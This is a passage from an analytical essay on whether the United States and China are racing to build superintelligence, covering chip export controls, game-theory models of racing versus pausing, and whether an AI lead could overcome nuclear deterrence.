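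The chip shortage makes China's intentions harder to judge. A country that wanted to race but couldn't get enough chips would train fewer huge models and look for practical uses for smaller ones, but so would a country with no interest in superintelligence. China's emphasis on adoption could therefore be a choice or a way of coping with the shortage, and the spending figures don't show which.

The Chinese government's behaviour towards American chips reveals more about what it expects from AI. In 2025 Chinese regulators, who wanted to build up domestic chipmakers, discouraged companies from ordering certain Nvidia chips that the US government was willing to let them buy. The *Financial Times* reported that the regulators told the largest companies to stop ordering one of these chips altogether. That makes sense for a government planning to compete in AI for decades, but it would be strange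 for one that expected superintelligence within a few years and thought the first country to build it would rule the world.

### Who tells the race story?

Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI governance, who concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He disputes that China's government is trying to reach superintelligence first and use it to dominate other countries, but he does not deny that China competes in AI.

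Rendall and colleagues largely agree. They see less secrecy and weaker technology controls than in the nuclear arms race, and they note that China does not obviously talk or act in public as if it wants to win a race to superintelligence. They think some of those who spread the story of a race probably believe it, but they note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. They compare this with earlier cases in which groups exaggerated a foreign threat when they had inside information and stood to gain from a tough policy.

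American companies often bring up China when they argue for policies they want. In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that the race would be effectively over if Chinese developers could train on copyrighted work and American companies couldn't. In an August 2026 essay, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg stressed "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Anthropic has used the rivalry to argue for stricter controls on chips. Nvidia, which sells the chips, has used it to argue for looser controls, saying that Chinese customers who can't buy American products will turn to Chinese suppliers.

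Companies' claims are weak evidence about China when they draw opposite conclusions from the same rivalry and each conclusion suits the company's business. A company may still be right. A chipmaker, for example, may have good information about its Chinese competitors as well as a reason to exaggerate their strength.

Supporters of the race story can reply that Wu and Liang have themselves announced the goal, so Americans did not make it up entirely. They can add that China could have a secret programme, as the United States did in the 1940s. There have also been a few signs of tighter control. In early 2025, for example, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. This is far less secretive than the Manhattan Project, but it suggests that the government values what these people know.

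A better reply is that China's abilities matter more than its intentions. Chinese laboratories are some months behind the American ones and would benefit from any pause they did not join. If they reached AGI while pursuing profits, the Chinese state could then take control of it, even if it had not wanted AGI before. This is a reasonable worry for an American official. It supports watching Chinese laboratories closely and keeping some lead over them, but it is a much weaker reason for a crash programme than a rival already racing to build AGI would be.

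Belief in a race could also create one. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the idea takes hold that the United States is doing so. In the 2024 commission's report, American advisers urge Congress to acquire AGI first, with help from the Pentagon. Chinese officials could use that report in Beijing the way American officials use Alibaba's speeches in Washington. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) observes that each country already sees the other as the problem.

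### What chip policy reveals

American policy on selling AI chips to China has gone back and forth, though a government that was sure it was in a decisive race would try very hard to keep the best chips from its rival. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip the company had weakened to comply with earlier rules. It allowed those sales again in July. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the much more powerful H200 under certain conditions, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue.

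The H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip, but it was far better than anything China could make in large numbers. If American leaders believed that a lead in AI would decide who controlled the world, a quarter of the revenue was very little to accept in return for reducing that lead. Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening as a sign that the US government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

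Sacks and other officials offered a different explanation. They wanted Chinese developers to stay dependent on American chips, so that Huawei would not capture the Chinese market and then compete with Nvidia elsewhere. That strategy can make sense in a long commercial competition for market share, but it is a bad one in a short race to superintelligence, because the buyer can use the chips to train a frontier model long before dependence on American suppliers harms it. The officials who defended the sales were evidently thinking of the commercial competition, even though they and their colleagues often talked about a race to superintelligence.

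The government has since tightened the rules on data centres outside China, where Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips without having to import them. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that month that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to rented chips abroad.

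If that estimate is right, chip controls can hold back a Chinese laboratory considerably, and the decision to sell the H200 gave up more than its defenders suggested. The new rule also came into force on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, so he was willing to annoy China over chips when he wanted to. American policy seems to result from bargaining among officials who fear China's military, officials who want to sell to China, and a president who wants trade deals. They can all say they are trying to win the AI race because they have never had to agree on what winning means.

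## Would a state that doubts the danger do better to race?

A government that sees little danger in AI could gain military and economic advantages by racing, at a risk it considers too small to worry about. But its rival might start racing in response, and both could end up worse off. Whether racing is the better choice therefore depends on what each government believes about the danger and what it expects the other to do.

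Researchers have used game theory to model AI races since at least 2013. Their models can help identify what a government would have to believe for racing to make sense. They can't predict what Washington or Beijing will do, because nobody can measure how bad either government thinks defeat or extinction would be.

### Two games that are easy to confuse

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sums up a common argument for racing: if we don't build AGI, they will, and that would be worse. The argument treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced.

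Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, worked out when this description is right. In their model, built for the research organisation RAND, two countries each choose between a normal pace of development and an accelerated pace with fewer precautions. Reaching AGI first is worth A, and reaching it second is worth B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance drops to x. If either accelerates, both incur a penalty c, which covers dangers such as loss of control, misuse and war.

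Suppose that being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2, and a country that holds back alone has a 25% chance of being first. If c is 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each cell gives Country 1's payoff and then Country 2's.

| | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Country 1 accelerates | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

Country 1 gets 7 instead of 6 by accelerating if Country 2 holds back, and 5 instead of 3 if Country 2 accelerates. Country 2 reasons the same way, so both accelerate and get 5 each, though each would have gotten 6 if both had held back.

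If c rises to 3, the payoffs change.

| | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| Country 1 accelerates | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

Country 1 now does better to hold back if Country 2 does, but it still does better to accelerate if Country 2 accelerates. This is a trust game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. Mutual restraint and a race are both stable outcomes, and which one happens depends on what each country expects the other to do.

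The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust game when c exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B), a country's expected gain from accelerating alone. In the example, that gain is 0.25 × 8, or 2. Since c depends on how likely a disaster is, a government that doubts the danger will give c a low value and see a prisoner's dilemma where a more worried government sees a trust game.

Neither country would hold back alone in either game. Abraham and colleagues assume that one country's acceleration exposes both to the full harm, so a country that holds back alone lowers its chance of winning without making itself any safer.

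*The Manhattan Trap* argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust game. If superintelligence could defeat any army, a rival might start a war to prevent its development, losing control of it would be ruinous, and the few people in charge of it could take over their own country. States that understood this would prefer that nobody built it. In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one in nine, so a treaty could work even if inspections were far from perfect.

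The numbers are already based on the assumption that racing is terrible, though, and a government that doubts this would choose different ones. It would also need stronger assurances about its rival, as another of the paper's examples shows. In that example, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of any superintelligence it builds. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. A treaty that cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to 5% would reverse the decision. But if American officials put their own risk at 1%, the treaty would have to bring the Chinese chance below 1%, which is much harder to promise.

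### How rivalry wears away caution

States can choose how careful to be as well as whether to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that each pick a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding a disaster. "Enmity" measures how much teams dislike losing to each other. At 0 they don't care who succeeds, and at 1 they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

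Suppose two teams have maximum enmity, neither knows its own capability or the other's, and capability can affect the score as much as safety can. Each team then chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance of disaster is 80%. If the two teams' enmity falls by half, they take every precaution and the risk disappears.

Information increases the risk in this model. If the two teams with maximum enmity know each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a rival close behind has a strong reason to drop its precautions.

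Armstrong and colleagues assumed that every team knows how risky it is to cut corners, so no team in their model doubts the danger. The high risks above also come from teams with maximum enmity, for which a disaster is no worse than a rival's success. Most people would rather lose a race than die, which in this model means lower enmity. The two-team example shows how much difference lower enmity can make.

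### When a shared pause holds

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) allow catastrophe to be much worse than defeat. Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, but their formulas are simple enough that a sceptic can try other numbers.

Two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safe. Winning safely is worth 1. Losing to a rival whose system is safe is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Catastrophe is worth −C to both states. If W is 1, losing is worth 0, and C measures how far catastrophe falls below defeat. If C is then 5, catastrophe is five times as far below defeat as defeat is below victory.

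The safety level, s, is the chance that the winner keeps control of its system. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races, so a racing state that wins has a 15% risk of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of experts, and note that such surveys are very uncertain.

Two equally capable states that make the same choice each have a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, it gains speed by skipping safety work. This gain is (1 − s)/σ, where σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. With σ at 0.1, the gain is 1.5. That multiplies the racing state's odds of winning by e^1.5, or about 4.5, so its chance rises to 82% and its rival's falls to 18%.

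A state will keep to a shared pause if racing alone would add more danger than advantage. For equal states this requires

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^−1.5) × 0.5 − 1.

With W = 1 and s = 0.85, the threshold is about 1.6, so catastrophe has to be only somewhat worse than defeat.

Pausing while the rival races requires

C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (e^1.5 − 1) × 0.5 − 1,

which comes to about 8.9. The bar is higher because a lone pause achieves so little. It cuts the total chance of catastrophe only from 15% to about 12%, since the rival will probably win anyway, and it cuts the pausing state's own chance of victory from 50% to 18%.

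Roussel and colleagues describe four possible outcomes, which they call worlds. For equal states with these numbers, a C below 1.6 leads to "Preemption", in which both race. A C between 1.6 and 8.9 leads to "Trust", in which each will pause if it expects the other to. A C above 8.9 leads to "Safe Harmony", in which each pauses whatever the other does.

The fourth world, "Subversion", arises only when one state is clearly ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, and C is 2. The leader pauses even if its rival races, because it will probably win anyway and has little reason to add a 15% risk. The laggard races, because cutting corners is its best hope of catching up. President Trump is confident that the US is ahead, and in this model a country confident of its lead has less reason to race than the country behind it. But the model also assumes that the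 leader keeps its lead during a pause, which Trump evidently doubts.

### What one doubter can do

Roussel and colleagues assume that both states agree about the risk. They suspect that differing beliefs would matter but don't model them. A small change to their formulas gives some idea of the effect.

In the original formulas, the 15% describes how much safety work a racing state skips, so a lower figure means it skips less and gains less speed. But a government that doubts the danger can skip just as much work and gain just as much speed, while thinking the work was mostly unnecessary. The calculation below therefore goes beyond the paper by holding the speed gain at 1.5 and changing only the risk a state believes it is taking. It keeps W at 1.

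| Risk the state sees in racing | C needed to keep a shared pause | C needed to pause alone |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1% | 38 | 171 |
| 0.1% | 387 | 1,738 |

This change greatly affects the threshold for a shared pause. If the speed gain shrank along with the perceived risk, as it does in the original formulas, the threshold at 1% would be less than 4.

Suppose two equally capable states agree on how bad a catastrophe would be (C = 5), but one thinks racing carries a 15% risk and the other thinks 1%. They would value the possible outcomes as follows.

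| Outcome for the state | Believer (15%) | Doubter (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races and its rival pauses | 0.08 | 0.77 |
| It pauses and its rival races | −0.43 | 0.14 |
| Both race | −0.33 | 0.45 |

The believer would rather pause if its rival paused, but the doubter does better by racing whatever the believer does. Once the doubter races, the believer's payoff is −0.33 if it races and −0.43 if it pauses, so it races too, even though it thinks the result is a disaster. One doubter is therefore enough to start a race between states that have exactly the same values.

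Even by its own estimate of the risk, the doubter doesn't gain from racing once the believer responds. It hoped for 0.77 but gets 0.45, less than the 0.50 it would have had from a shared pause. If the believer was right about the risk, the doubter's outcome falls from 0.50 to −0.33. So a doubtful state does better to race if its rival will race anyway, or if it is confident in its estimate of the risk and its rival will stay paused. If its rival would pause only in return for a pause, the doubter does slightly better to pause too.

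However, the doubter would prefer to race if a pause reduced the value of success by more than about 11%, for example by delaying new medicines. At a perceived risk of 0.1%, a reduction of just over 1% would be enough. A government that doubts the danger could therefore refuse a pause for ordinary economic reasons without being reckless by its own standards.

Suspicion can also start a race. With C at 5, the believer will pause if it sees at least a 20% chance that its rival will pause, but with C at 2, it needs to see about a 79% chance. An only moderately worried government might therefore race because a few speeches make its rival sound like a doubter, even if the rival privately shares its worries. Trump's remarks that AI dangers are a hoax could have this effect in Beijing whether or not he means them.

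With more than two developers, the least worried one has even more influence. Rendall and colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse". If ten governments make honest but imperfect estimates of a risk, the lowest estimate is probably too low, and the government that made it is the most likely to go ahead. A government that is much less worried than the others should treat that as some evidence that it is wrong.

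### Worried states can race too

A state that believes in the danger may also start the race. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the prospect of even an enormous catastrophe might not deter anyone. In Tan's model, the first state to deploy AGI takes nearly the whole prize, and a catastrophe harms both states by the same amount, D. If the AGI went wrong, a state would suffer D whether it had led or followed, so D cancels out when the state decides whether to go first. Tan calls the result a "suicide region", in which states deploy AGI even though they expect it to leave them worse off.

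The cancellation depends on what a state's rival does if the state waits. Tan assumes that the rival will then deploy its own AGI, with the same chance of disaster. If so, waiting is pointless because it can't prevent the catastrophe. In a trust game, however, the rival might wait too. Tan accepts that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, and says the cancellation applies once a race is under way. Whether it applies to the United States and China therefore depends on how committed they already are to racing, and the evidence that China is racing to superintelligence is weak.

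In Tan's model, concern about safety can also make a state go faster. Suppose a government thinks its own AGI has a 90% chance of being safe, but its rival's has only an 80% chance. It then believes that going first would reduce the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points. Tan calls the value of this reduction the "saviour premium". The worse the catastrophe would be, the larger the premium and the stronger the reason to hurry. Each government can believe it is the more careful one, though at least one must be wrong.

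Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build a healthy lead so that it could "cash in" part of it later by spending extra time on alignment. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes the leader will use its lead for safety. They think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. Someone who accepts Aschenbrenner's argument should at least want a commitment about when the country would slow down and what it would do with the time.

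In Tan's formulas, the reason for going first disappears as the loser's share of the benefits approaches half. Tan therefore proposes sharing the benefits, as well as making developers liable for unsafe deployment. A government that doubts the danger might prefer sharing to a pause, because sharing doesn't require anyone to agree about the danger. But the state that expects to win would have to give up much of what it was racing for.

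### What the models leave out

Nobody knows the values of W and C, and the conclusions depend heavily on both. With a 15% risk, raising C from 1.5 to 1.7 turns an inevitable race into a trust game. Roussel and colleagues think governments' estimates of C are rising. They cite Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, an international summit in Britain that November and new government safety institutes. But Trump has since revoked Biden's order, so the American government has moved in the other direction, at least officially.

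The pause they assume is also unusually attractive, because it has no drawbacks and still ends with one state safely building superintelligence. A real pause would delay the benefits of AI and might never end.

What a pause leads to can even change how the fear of defeat affects the case for racing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a different model, which treats subjugation by a rival as equal to a catastrophe. The paper acknowledges that states would probably prefer conquest by humans to destruction by AI, and adds that accounting for this could make racing more tempting when the perceived risk is low, because a state that raced and lost would lose less. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a milder defeat makes racing less tempting, because someone wins even during a pause and winning matters less when defeat is milder.

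Treating each state as a single player is another problem. In September 2026, the heads of the leading American AI companies wanted to slow down and the president didn't. The United States acted like a doubter because its president was one. Roussel and colleagues mention that presidential elections come every four years and push politicians towards short-term choices. Elections also make American promises less reliable, because a believer who agrees to a pause may be replaced by a doubter before it ends, and China would have to allow for that.

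Most of these models give each state only one move, but states can change course. Abraham and colleagues modeled a game in which the countries choose again in every round until one of them develops AGI. If a country accelerates, its rival can punish it by accelerating for the rest of the game. Cooperation can last if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and both countries do better under shared restraint than in a race until then. But if AGI might arrive in the next round, the threat of punishment is a much weaker deterrent, because the game could end before the rival can respond. This suggests that restraint is easier to establish early, when fewer people believe it is necessary.

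*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) has the most useful model of partial caution. Two firms can change their speed at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster is possible only when the more capable firm goes beyond what safety research can handle, and the risk rises the further it goes. The firms can therefore keep working, but at the pace of safety research. Fudenberg and Koh model firms that care only about profit, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

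The main analysis covers stable outcomes in which firms respond to the current state of the race and not to its history. When the risk is low, racing is the only such outcome. At intermediate levels, firms may either race or keep pace with safety research, and when the risk is high, they no longer race. Faster safety research also favours restraint, as does patience, because a patient firm cares more about the future profits that a disaster would destroy.

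Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival reacts. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information increases the danger. The results probably differ because Armstrong's teams choose once and cannot respond to each other, so learning that a rival is close behind only makes them more desperate. When rivals can respond, information also lets them detect cheating. The United States and China can respond to each other, so Fudenberg and Koh's result seems more relevant to them, provided each can check what the other is doing.

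Other models also link higher risk with more restraint. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a model by Domingos and Han in which strategies compete over many generations. The most common strategy is to always take the unsafe option when the maximum risk of a setback is 10%, and to start safely and then copy the opponent when it is 90%. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) found that adding existential risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

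Models that allow gradual caution and repeated choices give states more ways to avoid a race, but they still assume that everyone knows the true risk. A government that believes the risk is low will tend to behave like a player in a low-risk game, even if the risk is high.

### Is doubt a reason to ignore the danger?

The political scientist James Fearon, who contributed to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), questions whether anyone can usefully define superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues read his question as a reason for discounting the threat. They reply that a danger can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, and give viruses as an example.

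The reply is correct but limited, since people have also failed to conceive of many things that never happened. If superintelligence is hard to imagine, that is a reason to be unsure about the risk rather than to put it at zero or assume it is large. As evidence that the risk is worth worrying about, Rendall and colleagues cite a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, signed by many leading AI experts, a good number of them independent of industry. They conclude that it would be foolish to ignore such concerns "even if one thinks they are probably unfounded".

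A danger that is "probably unfounded" can still pose a substantial risk. Suppose an official is 90% sure that the danger is imaginary, but sees a 10% chance that Roussel and colleagues' figure of 15% is right. That official should decide as if the risk were 1.5%. With the speed gain still fixed and W at 1, the official should keep to a shared pause if C is at least about 25.

Whether C is that high depends on how bad defeat would be. Suppose a government thinks losing the race would be as bad as losing 1% of its population. Everyone's death would then be about 100 times worse, and the government should keep to a shared pause if it sees a risk of even 0.4%. If it thinks losing would mean enslavement, C might be only 2 or 3, and the official who is 90% sure should race. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" implies that C is below zero. But the physicist Arthur Compton, discussing whether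 the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run any chance of ending humanity.

One objection to this reasoning is that a large enough imaginary disaster could justify any sacrifice, however unlikely the disaster. That is a good objection to Compton's position. At a risk of one in a million, C would have to be nearly 390,000 to support a shared pause, and most governments would reasonably refuse. The objection is weaker at the official's 1.5%, since governments routinely prepare for wars and epidemics that they consider less likely than that in any given year. Much lower estimates of the risk could also justify smaller precautions than a pause, such as funding more alignment research or testing models more thoroughly.

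Fearon's scepticism also applies to the benefits of winning. If nobody can say what a superintelligence would be like, nobody can be confident that it would let its owner dominate the world. Fearon also doubts that it could overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. In the extended version of Roussel and colleagues' formula, the threshold for a shared pause depends on the winner's advantage, W, divided by the perceived risk. If a government cuts its estimates of both in the same proportion, with the risk falling from 15% to 1%, its threshold is still 1.6, so its scepticism gives it no new reason to race.

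A government has the strongest reason to race when it doubts the danger and is sure of what it would gain by winning. Trump's public remarks express both views. He could be right about both, but he would need separate evidence for each, because an AI powerful enough to defeat every rival would also be unusually dangerous to lose control of.

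## Does the military case for speed hold if extinction is left out?

Even if AI never escapes human control, developing it quickly for military use could still be a mistake, because people can do great harm with technology they control. Nuclear weapons, for example, are dangerous even though they have never escaped human control. Speed therefore still needs a sound military justification, and part of the military argument for it is sound.

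### What a lead could buy

An army with better equipment loses fewer of its own soldiers. In 1991 an American-led coalition won a ground war in 100 hours against Iraqi forces that were about as numerous and had had plenty of time to dig in. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, gives the losses as 292 coalition dead against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis, and 31 coalition tanks against more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner credits a 20-to-30-year lead in technology such as guided bombs and tank sights that worked in dust storms.

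A rival that expects to lose like that is less likely to start a war. But a country that falls behind can lose territory. James Fearon notes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine hold back Russia. People can therefore die if a defence ministry waits too long for better evidence.

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to open a much wider gap. He argues that billions of automated scientists could give a country a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's was. He fears that a dictator with such power could make the dictatorship permanent, using robot police and near-perfect lie detection to prevent coups and uprisings.

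Aschenbrenner's hope of using part of a lead for safety depends on how long the lead is. A country could stop for six months to check its systems if it were two years ahead, but not if it were two months ahead. But the main purpose of stopping would be to make sure people can control superhuman AI, so a government with no doubts about control has little reason to stop. It could still use the time to prepare for new weapons. Aschenbrenner worries, for instance, that superintelligence could remove the scientific limits on North Korea's biological weapons programme.

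The political scientist Sarah Kreps defends speed for a different reason. She thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when states can't tell how far their rivals have got and tend to assume the worst. Faster progress would shorten that period, provided rivals could track it through signs such as published test results and each side's use of computing power. AGI might then help prevent wars by showing leaders how, for example, a blockade could escalate.

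The Gulf War is a good reason to give soldiers better equipment soon. It supports a race to superintelligence only if a lead in general AI would also produce overwhelming military power. Against China or Russia, that power would have to overcome nuclear weapons.

### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

A country that can destroy an invader's cities is very hard to conquer, however weak it is otherwise. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but Fearon points out that its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. To gain a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear power, a country would have to destroy the other side's weapons before they could be used, or intercept them in flight.

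Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could let a country disable an enemy's nuclear forces before launch and intercept missiles that are fired. Better sensors could find mobile missile launchers and even the quietest submarines. Millions of mouse-sized drones could slip across the border and sabotage nuclear forces on the ground. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

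Fearon doubts this, partly because the attacker would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same moment, in an operation that nobody can rehearse. An attacker with an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 100 targets would have only a 37% chance of destroying them all. In practice the chances would not be independent, since one wrong assumption about how submarines hide could leave a whole fleet intact. A superintelligence could run better simulations, but nobody could check them against a real nuclear war.

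In the podcast interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, the two researchers conclude that even if a first strike were 95% effective, the surviving 5% of a Russian or Chinese arsenal could do vast damage to the United States. Such a strike on an arsenal of 600 warheads, roughly what China had in 2025, would leave 30.

The defender could also make the attacker's job harder. It could surround its launchers with decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or keep missile submarines in inland waters such as Lake Baikal, beyond the reach of enemy submarine hunters. Against missile defences, it could use hypersonic weapons that change course unpredictably, or avoid missiles altogether. Fearon asks why smugglers who can bring huge volumes of drugs into a country could not bring in small nuclear devices. Russia has been developing Poseidon,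 a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

Fearon's argument is weakest on timing. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* observes that military technology has so far advanced slowly enough for rivals to protect their nuclear forces, and warns that automated research could change that. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. Countries with weaker AI would then struggle to build countermeasures quickly enough. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* estimates that a country with a sufficient lead would need two to five years to break out.

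A nuclear power that fell far behind and did nothing might therefore be in danger. But two to five years is long enough to build decoys or disconnect a command network, and a worried government could start now. Even with cheaper hardware, the attacker wouldn't know whether its plan would work. A disarming strike seems unlikely to succeed against a large, well-hidden arsenal, though it is more likely to succeed against a small or badly protected one.

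Even trying to make such a strike possible could backfire. If the United States built a nearly perfect missile shield, a rival might hide bombs in American cities. If American sensors began to find a rival's launchers, the rival might keep its missiles ready to fire at a moment's notice. Either response could leave Americans less safe, even if every AI system worked as intended.

AI could still matter a great deal in a limited war between nuclear powers. Fearon compares such a war to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear escalation, so the side that cares more about the outcome may beat the side with the better army. A lead in AI might decide who holds a disputed island, but it would not let the country ahead dictate terms to everyone else.

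### How big a lead, and how long would it last?

Even if superintelligence could overwhelm today's armed forces, getting it first might not be enough to dominate a rival that also has advanced AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give the example of a country with AI at level 30 on an imagined scale of progress. It might completely dominate a rival at level 15, but perhaps not one at level 29. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* likewise considers China unlikely to lose its place as a great power if its AI stays nearly as good as America's. If they are right, a country needs to avoid falling far behind, which is much easier than always being first.

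A small lead could become a large one in an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an ever faster rate. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months might then be decisive. Rendall and colleagues say that the use of AI coding agents in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of this process, but they also cite sceptics who expect procurement and production to slow everything down. Much of the disagreement about racing is about how fast progress will be, since a country can safely be slightly behind if progress is gradual, but perhaps not if it is explosive.

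Better AI also has to be turned into better weapons. Fearon imagines an AGI that designs a brilliant drone swarm. People would still have to build the factories, work out thousands of production details and teach an army to use the drones. He suspects that the most important military effect of AGI may be to make one country's arms industry far more efficient than any other's. That advantage would depend at least as much on competent government as on having the best model.

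Aschenbrenner answers that robots will do the building, and he thinks economies might grow by tens of per cent a year. If the leader's economy grew by 30% a year and its rival's by 3%, the leader would double its size relative to the rival in about three years. That would be a huge shift in power, but the rival would see it coming and have time to hide its missiles, copy the technology or attack.

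Copying a rival's AI model may be fairly easy. A state with skilled engineers could catch up by stealing the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a scale of five security levels, on which only the highest protects against a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. AI companies were generally thought to be at level two or three in 2025. A state could also train its own model on the answers a rival's model gives to ordinary customers, a method called distillation.

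Aschenbrenner agrees that theft is a risk. He wrote that someone could convey the key ideas behind an American model in an hour-long call, and that China could steal the finished AGI unless security improves greatly. His argument implies that faster American development without better security would mostly speed up both countries.

Anyone who stole American AI advances would still need chips to use them. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expects computing power to be the main limit on what other states can do with those advances. Chip controls and better security at the laboratories could therefore protect a lead more effectively than faster research.

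### A rival that fears it is losing

An attempt to gain a decisive advantage could start a war even if such an advantage were impossible. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) think it is "not at all clear" that AI could provide one, but they warn that a government that believed in such an advantage might attack before its rival gained it. Brundage adds that the balance of power could seem to change within weeks or months, which would leave little time for diplomacy.

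There are good reasons to think such an attack is unlikely. Rendall and colleagues expect many officials to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over ostensibly harmless research, although they note that the Americans did risk nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The winner of the race might therefore start a war by attacking a country that was about to catch up.

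A later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, is quoted in the newsletter Import AI. It says an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and lasting benefits from being first. Those are also the main reasons people give for racing, so using them to persuade a government to race also gives it a motive to attack.

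RAND has seen a milder version of this in exercises about the arrival of AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive government response, even though it would have meant bypassing normal procedures. The participants were playing a game, so this is only weak evidence about real officials.

To reassure China, Aschenbrenner would have the United States make it an offer once it was clear that the United States would win. China would get non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for rules on safety and proliferation. Patell and Guest explain why China might not believe the offer. A promise made today would have to bind a future government that could gain enormously by breaking it. New leaders might want different things, and so might the current ones once they had overwhelming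 power. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary.

Patell and Guest still think reassurance could help. A rival that isn't sure dominance is possible may need only moderate reassurance, and only until it catches up. That is a reason to start reassuring it while the outcome is uncertain. Aschenbrenner would make his offer after China had lost, when China would have the most to fear from a broken promise.

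Taiwan is the most likely place for these fears to cause a war, because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Aschenbrenner asks readers to imagine that most of the world's uranium had been in Berlin in 1960. China already claims the island, and the more both governments believe that AI will decide who leads the world, the more they will think Taiwan is worth fighting for.

AI could also affect the fighting itself. Fearon thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack, and he says those forces are already too vulnerable to Chinese missiles. He proposes making launchers, submarines and bombers harder to find and investing in backup communications. The United States could do all of this without superintelligence. He guesses that AI will generally favour defenders, because attackers have to expose themselves by crossing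 ground.

### Would faster progress make things clearer?

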